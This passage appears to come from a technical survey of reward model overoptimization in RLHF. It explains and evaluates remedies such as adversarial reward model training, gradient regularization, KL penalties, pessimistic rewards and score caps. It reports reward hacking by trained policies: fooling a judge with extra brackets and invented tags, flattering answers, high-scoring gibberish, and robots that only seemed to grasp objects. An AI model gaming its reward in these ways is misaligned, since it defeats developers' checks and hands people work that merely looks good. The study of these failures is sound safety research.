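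A different measure of distance can make L small again. If the designers measure distance by the effect on the patient, 50 mg is far from 5 mg, and the altered prescription no longer counts as near. But they then need a measure that already reflects what matters to people. In the extreme case, they could define the distance between two states as the difference in their true value. L would then be exactly 1, but Wentworth's difficulty would return, because computing the distance would require knowing the true value, which the learned reward was supposed to approximate.

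The worst case may still be unlikely. The search picks changes that raise the learned score, and these needn't be the most harmful ones. Most small changes to a hospital's records, for example, don't alter a dose. If the true value is smooth and the search moves in a direction unrelated to it, the typical loss in n dimensions is about Lδ/√n. With 10,000 dimensions, that is 1% of the limit, Lδ.

Sometimes, though, a harmful change raises the score. If a reward model for factory designs rewards speed but has learned too little about injuries, removing a small safety switch and leaving the rest of the design unchanged could raise the score and make the machine deadly. This also partly answers Grace's request for a slight difference with catastrophic results, since a modest error in how the model weighs speed against injury could be enough to make the design without the switch score higher.

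Far from the training data, the guarantee no longer holds, but a bad outcome isn't certain. Jenner expected most strange states to be bad for people. But a critic in the discussion of generated faces expected most good futures to seem strange from today's perspective too, and confining an AI system to familiar states would rule out those futures along with the bad ones.

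## Remedies for errors near the data

Developers can reduce errors near the data by finding answers that the reward model overrates and then retraining the model, or by steering the policy away from narrow peaks in the score. In experiments, both approaches delay overoptimization but don't rule it out. People can also keep correcting the reward model while the policy trains, but this protects only against mistakes that can still be undone.

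### The adversarial training loop

Adversarial training of a reward model repeats four steps:

1. Search for bad answers that the reward model scores highly.
2. Label each one as worse than an ordinary answer to the same prompt.
3. Add these pairs to the training data and retrain the reward model.
4. Search the new reward model for new mistakes.

For image classifiers, the second step is easy because a tiny pixel change leaves the correct label unchanged. (This kind of training also improved the results of long searches on image classifiers.) The step is harder for text, because a text with a surprisingly high score may really be good, and having people check every text is expensive. Methods for text therefore try to search only among answers that are probably bad.

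### Searching where two reward models disagree

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* introduces Adv-RM, which uses a second reward model to identify bad answers. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking language model to write answers that the target model scores highly and the second model scores very low. If the target's score R₁ is above the average for ordinary answers to the prompt, the attacker earns

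R₁ − λR₂

where R₂ is the second model's score. Otherwise it earns less. Both scores are on a scale where the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, and the researchers tried values of λ from 8 to 12. With λ at 10, an answer that scores 1 on the target and −2 on the second model earns 21, while an answer that scores 3 on both earns −27. When the researchers weighted the two models equally, the attack's success rate fell from 93% to 16%.

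Disagreement indicates low quality only when it is unusually large. Among ordinary answers, its correlation with the true reward was −0.05, but among the attacker's answers it was −0.70. Adv-RM therefore keeps only answers whose disagreement is at least 1.96 standard deviations above the ordinary level.

Bukharin and colleagues attacked three leading reward models and asked people to check the results. Between 79% and 100% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 13% to 20% for a method that replaces words with synonyms. One reward model overrated answers that merely repeated the prompt, another overrated long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third overrated answers without punctuation. Attacks on one model rarely worked on the others, which suggests that the attacks mostly exploited quirks of a single network.

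The researchers then added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each with an ordinary answer marked as preferred, and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Adding many more pairs made the policies trained on the reward model worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar to one another.

Policies trained on the repaired reward model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as usual. In a test that used a large reward model as the true reward, the true reward peaked only slightly higher than with ordinary training, and the main benefit was a smaller decline after the peak. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

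Adv-RM can't find answers that both reward models overrate. Suppose each extra paragraph raises the target model's score by 0.2 and the second model's by 0.1. With λ at 10, each extra paragraph changes the attacker's reward by 0.2 − 10 × 0.1 = −0.8, so the attacker learns to avoid the extra length that a policy would exploit. In the test with a known true reward, policies trained on the repaired model showed little drift toward long answers, but this search would not reliably find such a trend.

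### Searching among likely words

*Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) proposes REFORM, a method that stays closer to ordinary text. It uses one language model that follows the recorded preferences, and so tends to write good answers, and another trained on the same preferences reversed, which tends to write bad ones. At each step, REFORM considers only the most likely next tokens and picks ones that lower the reward model's score for the good answers and raise it for the bad ones.

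The method does this for the 5% of training pairs that the reward model already ranks most confidently. It keeps a new answer only if that answer reverses the ranking, then adds the corrected pair to the training data. The reward model learned only from complete answers but has to score unfinished ones during the search, so its guidance is approximate.

Pathmanathan and Huang tested REFORM on two datasets about harmful and harmless answers. They made the test answers wordier, or capitalized, repeated or misspelled their harmful words. On average, these changes reduced the accuracy of the retrained reward models less than that of the originals, though capitalization was a slight exception. On unchanged answers, retraining lowered accuracy from 63.28% to 62.69% on one dataset (three of 512 test pairs) and from 68.75% to 67.01% on the other (nine of 512). Policies trained on the retrained reward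 models were also slightly less harmful.

Overrated bad answers matter more for optimization than underrated good ones, because a search for high scores will pass over underrated answers. REFORM was clearly better than simpler methods at finding underrated good answers, but only about as good at finding overrated bad ones. It is therefore less certain that REFORM helps against overoptimization than that it improves accuracy on reworded text.

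### Training against one kind of edit

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested whether training a reward model against one attack protects it from others. Most of their attacks edited a rejected answer for up to 512 steps, stopping if it scored higher than the preferred answer. Another attack inserted an unrelated sentence into a good answer and succeeded if the score rose. The table gives success rates, with the average number of steps in brackets. Failed attacks count as 512 steps.

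| Attack | Ordinary training | Training against gradient-guided swaps | Four training methods combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos and moved, repeated or deleted words | 93.3% (98) | 73.7% (226) | 62.7% (276) |
| Gradient-guided token swaps | 95.3% (94) | 68.3% (258) | 64.7% (272) |
| Plausible words proposed by a language model | 99.3% (49) | 97.0% (76) | 97.0% (83) |
| Inserted sentence | 2.33% | 2.04% | 0.03% |

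Training against gradient-guided swaps also helped against typos but hardly at all against inserted sentences. No combination stopped the plausible word changes, but successful attacks of that kind took about 70 steps on average instead of 45, so the training moved errors further from the original answers without removing them. Some of these successes may not reflect errors, because dozens of plausible word changes could turn a bad answer into a better one.

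The combined training also helped during reinforcement learning. A model judge preferred the resulting policies in about 46% of comparisons and those trained with an ordinary reward model in 39% to 43%. The resulting policies also stayed closer to their starting point, as measured by KL divergence per token.

### Where each search looks

The methods search at different distances from the data, so they miss different errors.

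| Method | Starting point | Limit on distance | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits, as in Tamber and colleagues | Existing answers | 512 steps | Errors in text unlike any existing answer |
| REFORM | A language model's likely next tokens | Each token must be likely | Errors that require improbable tokens |
| Adv-RM | A language model's ordinary answers | No fixed limit | Errors that both reward models share, and isolated errors with no gradual path to them |

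REFORM cannot find the gibberish that Zhang and colleagues discovered, and a search by edits would be unlikely to find it. Adv-RM could in principle find such strings, but only if the attacker's reward increased as its outputs changed from ordinary answers to gibberish.

A search may stop finding errors because it has become less effective, even if errors remain. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* describes an experiment in which training on small changes left image classifiers robust only in a tiny region around each input. Ordinary attacks on these classifiers failed, but changes found by attacking another network still fooled them. Adv-RM's failure to find errors after two rounds is therefore good evidence that the reward model resists that attack, but weaker evidence that it would resist a different one.

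### Steering the policy away from sharp peaks

Another approach leaves the reward model unchanged and alters how the policy trains on it. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that overoptimized policies often sit on sharp peaks of the learned reward. Let J(φ) be the average learned reward of a policy with parameters φ. Their method maximizes

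J(φ) − γ‖∇J(φ)‖²

The gradient norm ‖∇J(φ)‖ measures how quickly the average reward changes as the parameters change, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. To apply the penalty, the method computes the gradient, moves the parameters a tiny distance along it and computes the gradient again. The difference between the two gradients shows how to reduce the norm. This raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the answers.

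The theoretical argument has three steps:

1. Penalizing the gradient norm favors flat maxima, where small changes to the policy's parameters barely lower the reward.
2. If the learned reward is smooth and the policy adds normally distributed noise to a continuous action, a flat maximum limits how often two nearby actions have very different learned rewards.
3. If the true reward changes by at most L per unit of distance, two actions within a distance δ differ by at most Lδ in true reward. When their learned rewards differ by more than some larger amount K, the learned reward must be wrong about at least one of them.

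Let P be the probability that two actions drawn from the policy form such a pair. The reward model's Bradley-Terry loss, which measures its error in predicting preferences, then exceeds that of the true reward by at least

2 × (σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² × P

where σ is again the Bradley-Terry function. If K is 3, Lδ is 0.1 and one pair in ten is this sharp, the excess loss is at least 0.037. For comparison, a model that gives every pair even odds has a loss of 0.69.

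The formula gives only a minimum error, so reducing P removes one guaranteed source of error, but the reward model may still be wrong for other reasons. The theory also doesn't cover language models directly, because text isn't continuous. If distance means the number of edited characters, the true reward isn't smooth either, as the earlier prescription example shows. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring differences in meaning instead.

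### Gradient norms in practice

In an experiment on school mathematics, a small language model trained on scores from a slightly larger model that acted as judge. Without a penalty, the small model learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. Its gradient norm rose as its true accuracy began to collapse. In a summarization experiment, the gradient norm, the sharpness of the maximum and the reward model's loss fell together during each stage of training. These measurements support the link between sharp peaks and errors, although some other change in training could have affected all three quantities.

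Ackermann and colleagues compared their method with a KL penalty. For instruction following, the table shows how often a model judge preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer. For mathematics, it shows the share of test questions the policy answered correctly.

| Task and policy size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, 0.5 billion parameters | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
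| Instructions, 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Instructions, 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics with a model judge, 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Mathematics with a model judge, 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Mathematics with an exact answer check, 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Mathematics with an exact answer check, 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

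Gradient regularization did best in every row and helped most when the judge was easy to fool. It also helped when a fixed rule checked the answers, so part of the benefit may come from better training in general. The researchers attribute that gain to less emphasis on an easy formatting reward. They tuned both penalties for the instruction tasks but neither for mathematics, so the large differences in mathematics are less reliable.

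### Flat regions that are still wrong

Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method could favor a flat region where the learned reward is wrong. The method might even cause overoptimization there, while the low gradient norm makes training look safe. They didn't observe this in their experiments.

A steady slope far from the data could be such a region. In the earlier example, where the input is a single number x, suppose the policy's only parameter is x itself. Beyond x = 4, the learned reward rises at a constant slope of 0.2, so the penalty there is always γ × 0.2² = 0.04γ. A constant penalty doesn't affect which input is best, so the policy keeps increasing x while the true reward falls. By contrast, a spike that rises by 3 over a distance of 0.1 has a slope of about 30, so the penalty on its side is about 900γ, which discourages the policy from climbing it.

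If the learned reward levels off, the penalty can even push the policy outward. In the earlier curve with c = 10, the slope falls from 0.2 at x = 4 to 0.05 at x = 14, so the penalty falls from 0.04γ to 0.0025γ. The true reward at x = 14 is −5.6. The wide basins that Tiwari and colleagues found around some exploits could also be flat enough to avoid the penalty.

### Correcting the reward model with fresh labels

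A reward model is an example of what FAR.AI calls a helper, a learned system that developers use to train or check another AI system. FAR.AI's 2023 essay argues that optimizers will keep exploiting such helpers. FAR.AI's researchers gave a 20% chance that someone would solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that this would happen only afterward, and a 35% chance that nobody ever would. Their standard for solving it was lenient, since attackers could still gain permanent but limited advantages as long as they couldn't cause a catastrophe.

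The group's attack on the Go program KataGo shows that repairs can make an exploit take longer to learn without preventing it. A new attacker needed only 0.3% of KataGo's training time to win decisively. Against a hardened version, it needed 6% but still won.

One reply is that a reward model only has to be mostly right about the answers the current policy gives, not withstand every attack. If the policy finds an exploit, people see it among the answers they judge and mark it down, and the next version of the reward model stops rewarding it. Each batch of labels lets the policy safely improve a little further. On this view, poor robustness mainly means that developers need more labels, and larger models have so far learned well from limited human feedback.

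How many more labels people need to provide depends on how well each correction generalizes. Suppose 20 superficial features can each raise the score. If one label teaches the reward model to ignore a feature wherever it occurs, 20 labels are enough. If every combination of features needs its own label, it would take about a million. FAR.AI also worries that the policy could exploit the reward model faster than people can respond.

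*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested repeated correction over four rounds. In each round, a reward model with 7 billion parameters, standing in for human judges, compared new answers from the latest policy. The researchers trained a much smaller reward model on the comparisons, then used it to train a new policy. In the first round, the true reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats, but by the fourth round it stayed positive even at high divergence. Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained.

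The corrections worked best near the answers the policy had already given. In every round, the learned and true rewards diverged again once the new policy moved further from those answers. Keeping the comparisons from all rounds gave better results than using only the latest ones.

Correcting the reward model didn't necessarily correct a policy that had already exploited it. When Wolf and colleagues continued training the same policy from round to round, its average true reward never rose above zero in the last two rounds. Restarting from the original policy each time was much more reliable, because the new policy had never learned the old exploits. These results come from small models and a judge that was right by definition, so they are weak evidence about exploits that also fool people. FAR.AI mentions robots that learned to look as if they had grasped an object without holding it, a mistake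 that more labels from the same viewpoint would reinforce.

### When a correction comes too late

Repeated correction works when people see the behavior, recognize it as an exploit and can undo its effects. Flattery by a chatbot in training meets these conditions. The developers lose some time and money, but they can label the flattering answers, retrain the reward model and restart the policy.

Labeling an action afterward may improve the next system, but it can't undo irreversible harm. In Jenner's example, a planner causes a catastrophe before anyone can label the result. The risk also grows with the number of exploits. If each of 100 new exploits independently has a 1% chance of causing irreversible harm before people correct it, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. The argument that poor robustness only increases the number of labels needed therefore holds for answers that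 people can inspect and discard, but not for every action an AI system might take.

Developers could require human approval before a system carries out an irreversible plan, and add rejected plans to the training data. This works only if people can recognize the danger from the plan itself. In the factory design discussed earlier, someone would have to notice the missing safety switch before anyone built the machine.

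## Remedies for errors far from the data

Developers can keep an optimizer close to the training data, lower the learned reward away from that data, or cap the reward. Each approach can stop a search from following a rising score indefinitely. Most leave errors near the data in place, and all can rule out good results that are unlike the data.

### The KL penalty and its best policy

With a KL penalty, reinforcement learning maximizes

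average r(y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r(y) is the learned reward of answer y, π₀ is the original policy, π is the trained one, and β is the price of each nat. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalizing language models, derives the policy that maximizes this for a given prompt. Moving a little probability toward an answer y changes the objective at a rate of r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)), minus a constant. At the maximum this rate is the same for every answer, since otherwise moving probability from one answer to another would help. It follows that

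π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Planning by sampling, which came up in the dispute over generated faces, uses the same formula. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to statistical physics and control theory, and notes that language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

The penalty works well against very improbable text. The gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found scored about 26 points more than GPT-5's answers. If each of its 2,048 tokens were as unlikely as a random pick from a vocabulary of 50,000, moving from good answers to one such string would cost about 22,000 nats. That would pay off only if β were below 26/22,000, or about 0.0012. (Many similar strings might score as highly, which would lower the cost somewhat.)

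The KL penalty is much smaller for small changes to ordinary answers. Suppose that the original model adds a certain polite phrase to 1% of its answers, and that the phrase raises the learned reward by 1 point. Using it every time adds a KL divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats, so doing so increases the penalized reward whenever β is below about 0.2. A KL penalty therefore does little against an adversarial optimum near the data. The penalty also does not depend on quality, so a brilliant solution that the original model would write once in 10^12 attempts receives the same penalty as an equally rare piece of nonsense.

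A stronger penalty can help. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) raised the penalty's weight, β, from 0.01 to 0.1 while training a small language model. The learned reward fell, but a model judge chose the answers more often.

### Rare answers with enormous scores

Suppose that a language model gives a certain worthless answer with probability 10^−12, and that the learned reward scores it at a million, while ordinary answers score around zero. Raising its probability to 0.001 costs

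0.001 × ln(0.001 / 10^−12) + 0.999 × ln(0.999) ≈ 0.02 nats

The average learned reward rises by 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000. Even with β at 100, the penalty would be only 2 points. The policy still gives ordinary answers 99.9% of the time, so it is hardly any better or worse than before.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this is possible whenever the learned reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a score above t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−at). They pick a threshold t and raise the total probability of scores above it to c/t. Each of these scores is at least t, so the average rises by about c or more. If q was the original probability of a score above t, the KL divergence from the original distribution is at most about (c/t) × ln(1/q). For a heavy-tailed reward, ln(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence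 shrinks toward zero as t increases.

The table shows how much it takes to raise the average by about 10 points or more, for a heavy tail (q = 1/t³) and a light tail (q = e^(−t)).

| Threshold t | New probability of a score above t | Cost with the heavy tail (nats) | Cost with the light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

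The proof changes each text's probability by a factor that depends only on its score, so it applies to any language model whose reward depends only on the finished text. If errors make the learned reward heavy-tailed and the true reward is light-tailed, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high learned reward while its true reward stays near its original level. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. Z in the formula for the best policy is then infinite for every β, so no best policy exists.

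Training may not find such a policy, because many other policies also earn high rewards. Kwa and colleagues think the danger is greater when developers adjust β to hold the KL divergence near a target, as some do. The policy's ordinary answers could then get worse and contribute less to the KL divergence, which would leave room for more divergence in its extreme answers.

They also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, the best policy's true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero. This can fail without independence. In one of their examples, the true reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The error is zero unless the true reward is between −1 and 1, where it is normal with a standard deviation of 2. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true reward. But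 as one selects for higher and higher learned rewards, the average true reward levels off at 1 (the paper gives 0), because a very high learned reward is far more likely to come from a large error than from a high true reward.

### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for the Llama texts were approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed. Starling's scores for random tokens had a somewhat heavier tail than a normal distribution, but an outlier made that result ambiguous.

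Random samples provide little information about the most extreme scores, so the researchers also used gradients to search for high-scoring token sequences. The best sequence they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the Llama model's texts, and its probability under that model was about 10^−582. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the Llama model, but its average score would be only about 0.02 higher (the paper gives 0.026). Choosing the best of about 1.7 million ordinary answers would give the same divergence.

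This is reasonable evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in these two models, although a stronger search might have found higher scores. It also makes it harder to explain the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues observed, since light-tailed, independent errors shouldn't cause it. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on the true reward, for example because the features that inflate a score also make an answer worse. If so, a KL penalty can fail even when the errors are light-tailed.

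In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) found that the upper end of the score distribution varies widely from prompt to prompt. They use "heavy-tailed" differently, for prompts where many answers score close to a fixed maximum. They compared the KL penalty with a stricter one based on chi-squared divergence, under which an answer's weight grows in proportion to its score rather than exponentially. With scores from 0 to 1 and a penalty strength of 0.1, under the KL penalty an answer that scores 1 gets 148 times the weight of one that scores 0.5, while under the stricter penalty it gets twice the weight. The stricter penalty prevented overoptimization with up to 1,024 samples, but the answers soon stopped improving. A method that adjusted the penalty to each prompt reached a higher true reward.

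### Subtracting a penalty for unfamiliarity

Pessimism lowers the learned reward of each input according to how uncertain it is. One way to measure uncertainty is to train several reward models and see how much they disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive several such rules from one formula:

pessimistic reward = −β × ln(average of e^(−r/β))

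The formula averages over the possible rewards for a single answer. Suppose three reward models give answer A scores of 2, 4 and 6, and answer B scores of 3.4, 3.5 and 3.6. A has the higher plain average, 4 to 3.5. With β at 1, the formula gives A about 2.96 and B about 3.5, so B ranks higher. A very large β gives the plain average, and a β near zero gives the lowest of the three scores.

As with Adv-RM, disagreement gives little warning of errors that all the models share, such as a learned preference for length.

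Miao and colleagues derive a penalty from a single reward model's internal values. They consider every set of final-layer weights that would change the scores of ordinary answers only slightly, and use the lowest reward any of them gives. This amounts to subtracting a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance from the reward. They had already found that this distance is large for answers that exploit the reward.

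A pessimistic reward model may replace the KL penalty. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a policy trained on such a model did better without a KL penalty than with one.

### Prediction error as a sign of novelty

Yu, Wu and Block call their version of pessimism "caution". It reverses a technique called curiosity, which rewards an agent for reaching situations that it predicts badly. Caution works as follows:

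1. A language model writes ordinary answers to a set of training questions.
2. The first ten layers of the reward model, which stay fixed, turn each answer into a list of internal values.
3. A second, simpler network learns to predict those values.
4. For each new answer, the method subtracts a multiple of the squared prediction error from the learned reward. Best-of-n then picks the answer with the highest result.

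The second network has practiced only on ordinary answers, so it should predict badly when an answer is unusual.

Yu and colleagues analyze a simplified case in which answers are normally distributed vectors and both rewards are linear. Only the familiar directions affect the true reward. The learned reward is right about those but also puts arbitrary weights on the others. Let ρ be the standard deviation of this spurious part of the score divided by that of the true part. On average, best-of-n obtains a fraction 1/√(1 + ρ²) of the best true reward available among its n samples. If ρ is 1, that is 71%, however large n is. With a suitable penalty, the expected shortfall from the best true reward stays below a limit that doesn't depend on n, so the fraction lost approaches zero as n grows.

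They then show that prediction error can serve as the penalty. The two networks start with different random weights, and training on familiar directions makes their outputs match there. In the other directions the second network's weights never change, so the outputs still differ, and the difference grows the farther an answer extends in those directions. Melamed and colleagues showed that untrained weights like these make networks vulnerable to attack, and caution uses them to detect answers far from the training data. The result also holds, up to constant factors, for sufficiently large two-layer ReLU networks in which only the first layer is trained.

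The analysis assumes that unfamiliar directions never contain anything of value, so it can't show how many good answers the penalty would reject. The theory also fits the less successful version of the method better, because the proof assumes that the second network predicts a random network. In experiments on school mathematics, that version reached 74.9% accuracy with 512 samples, compared with 81.0% when the second network predicted the reward model's internal values at the same penalty strength.

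### Caution on three benchmarks

The table shows the peak accuracy of best-of-n and its accuracy with 512 samples. The second network was trained only on answers to school mathematics problems, so competition mathematics and general reasoning were outside its training data.

| Questions | Learned reward only | Reward with caution | Familiarity only |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
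| Competition mathematics | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| General reasoning | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

Penalizing unfamiliar answers greatly reduced the decline on school mathematics and general reasoning. But on the two harder sets, choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the learned reward worked even better. Part of the gain comes from formatting, because the instructions required a particular format for the final answer and, as Yu and colleagues explain, the penalty filters out answers that don't follow it. This helps on these tests, but the same penalty could reject a correct solution that uses an unusual method.

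The detector also makes errors. More elaborate second networks predicted the internal values better but gave lower accuracy, apparently because they could also predict the values of unusual answers. Best-of-n is a mild test of this weakness because it only chooses among answers the language model already writes. Yu and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning, which could train a policy to raise the learned reward and lower the prediction error together, or gradient ascent, which could search for inputs that do both.

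Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss errors on familiar ones. In the earlier example with a single number x, the data ends at x = 4, and beyond that point the learned reward rises with a slope of 0.2. Subtracting 0.04 times the squared distance beyond the data moves the highest point in this region to x = 6.5, where the true reward is about 2.3. (With a weaker factor of 0.01, the highest point is at x = 14, where the true reward is −5.6.) But the false spike at x = 3 is inside the data, so it gets no penalty and now has the highest score.

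### Lowering the score where a search ends up

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, changed the learned reward itself to design objects such as proteins, robots and superconductors from a fixed set of past results. During training, their method repeatedly starts from known designs, takes 50 steps of gradient ascent on the learned score, and lowers the score of the designs it reaches. It also raises the scores of the known designs so that scores don't fall everywhere.

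A simplified calculation shows the effect. Suppose that the network could set the score of each design independently. Let D be how often a design occurs in the data, μ how often the search ends there, and α the strength of the correction. The training objective would then give the design a score of

measured value − α × (μ/D − 1)

If the search ends at a design five times as often as the design occurs in the data, its score falls by 4α. If a design never occurs in the data, so that D is zero, the formula would lower its score without limit. A real network can't do this freely, because changing the score of one design also changes the scores of similar ones.

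Trabucco and colleagues proved that, if α is large enough and some smoothness assumptions hold, the learned scores of the designs the search reaches are on average no higher than their true values. Individual designs can still score too high. The final search stops after 50 steps because a longer one could leave the region where training has corrected the scores.

If α is too large, the search can't leave the known designs. The method therefore adjusts α during training so that the average score of the designs the search reaches is at most a fixed amount above that of the known designs. The method still lowers the scores of good new designs along with bad ones, because it has no data on which would have worked.

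Unlike a penalty for unfamiliarity, this training can also correct errors near the data. In the one-number example, gradient ascent would climb both the spike and the slope, and training would lower both. A different search method might still find errors that gradient ascent misses.

On seven design tasks, the conservative method's average normalized score was 0.985, compared with 0.750 for gradient ascent on an ordinary network and 0.852 when the search used the average of several networks. It was the only method to beat the best known design in every task. In one task, ordinary gradient ascent produced a four-legged robot that scored 0.293, although the dataset already contained one that scored 0.565.

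Later methods constrain the search in other ways. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) still uses conservative models as a baseline. Its other baselines include methods that pull designs back toward the data with a diffusion model, learn only to rank designs, or train the network's slopes to match improvements in the data. Kim and colleagues describe another approach, in which a generative model produces designs for a requested score.

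A simpler option is to forbid distant designs. *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025) rejects any wing shape that is too far from its 20 nearest neighbors in the training data. An optimizer can't exploit errors in a fixed distance formula as it might with a trained detector. But the rule also excludes every good wing beyond the limit and doesn't correct errors inside it.

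### Capping the score

A cap removes the reward for pushing a score ever higher. Fu and colleagues tried a simple ceiling, where any score above 5 counts as 5, and a smoother method that trains the policy on

σ(r − r_ref)

Here r_ref is the learned reward of an answer from the starting model, and σ is the Bradley-Terry function. The result is the reward model's estimate of the chance that a person would prefer the new answer. A lead of 5 points over r_ref gives 0.993, and a lead of 26 gives almost 1. Replacing a good answer that leads by 5 with gibberish that leads by 26 would therefore add only 0.007.

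The table compares several ways of transforming the reward. A model judge compared each policy with its starting model, with an adjustment for length.

| Reward used in training | Win rate | Answer length relative to the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.1% | 2.2 times |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of the running average | 0% | 3.4 times |
| Score rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1.3 times |
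| σ(r − r_ref) | 70.8% | 1.3 times |

The clipped score probably failed because its ceiling rose with the running average as the policy learned to score higher.

On another dataset, training on the original score made two of four language models collapse and a third gradually get worse. With the smooth cap, none of the three declined this way, and the fourth improved gradually with or without it. Fu and colleagues found that the cap barely improved the best policy reached during training and mainly kept policies good for longer. The cap also helped less with a training method that doesn't need a second network to estimate future rewards. Some of the benefit therefore comes from more stable training rather than from blocking errors far from the data.

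A cap prevents the rare enormous scores behind catastrophic Goodhart. With a ceiling of 5, the answer that scored a million adds at most 0.005 to the average instead of 1,000. But the cap has to apply to each answer separately. Kwa and colleagues point out that capping only the average makes matters worse. Once the average is near its maximum, the policy gains almost nothing from more reward, so the best policy has a KL divergence of almost zero and gets its reward from a few extreme answers.

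Even when the learned reward is capped, wrong inputs can reach the cap. If the cap in the one-number example is 2.5, the top of the spike and every x from 4.5 upward tie for the highest score. A search that starts in the data and stops once the score levels off ends near x = 4.5, where the true reward is almost the best possible. But one that picks at random among the tied inputs up to x = 100 gets a negative true reward about 94% of the time.

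A KL penalty can break such ties in favor of answers the original model was already likely to give. As with planning by sampling, bounded scores also limit how much more likely any answer can become, but the limit is loose if β is small. With scores between 0 and 1 and a β of 0.005, the default in the first set of experiments by Fu and colleagues, the odds of one answer relative to another could rise by a factor of 10^87.

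A cap also hides real differences among the best and worst outcomes. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an AI system that trades stocks. Profits are heavy-tailed, so a few huge gains or losses can matter more than everything else. If every loss beyond some limit gets the same reward, the system has no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.
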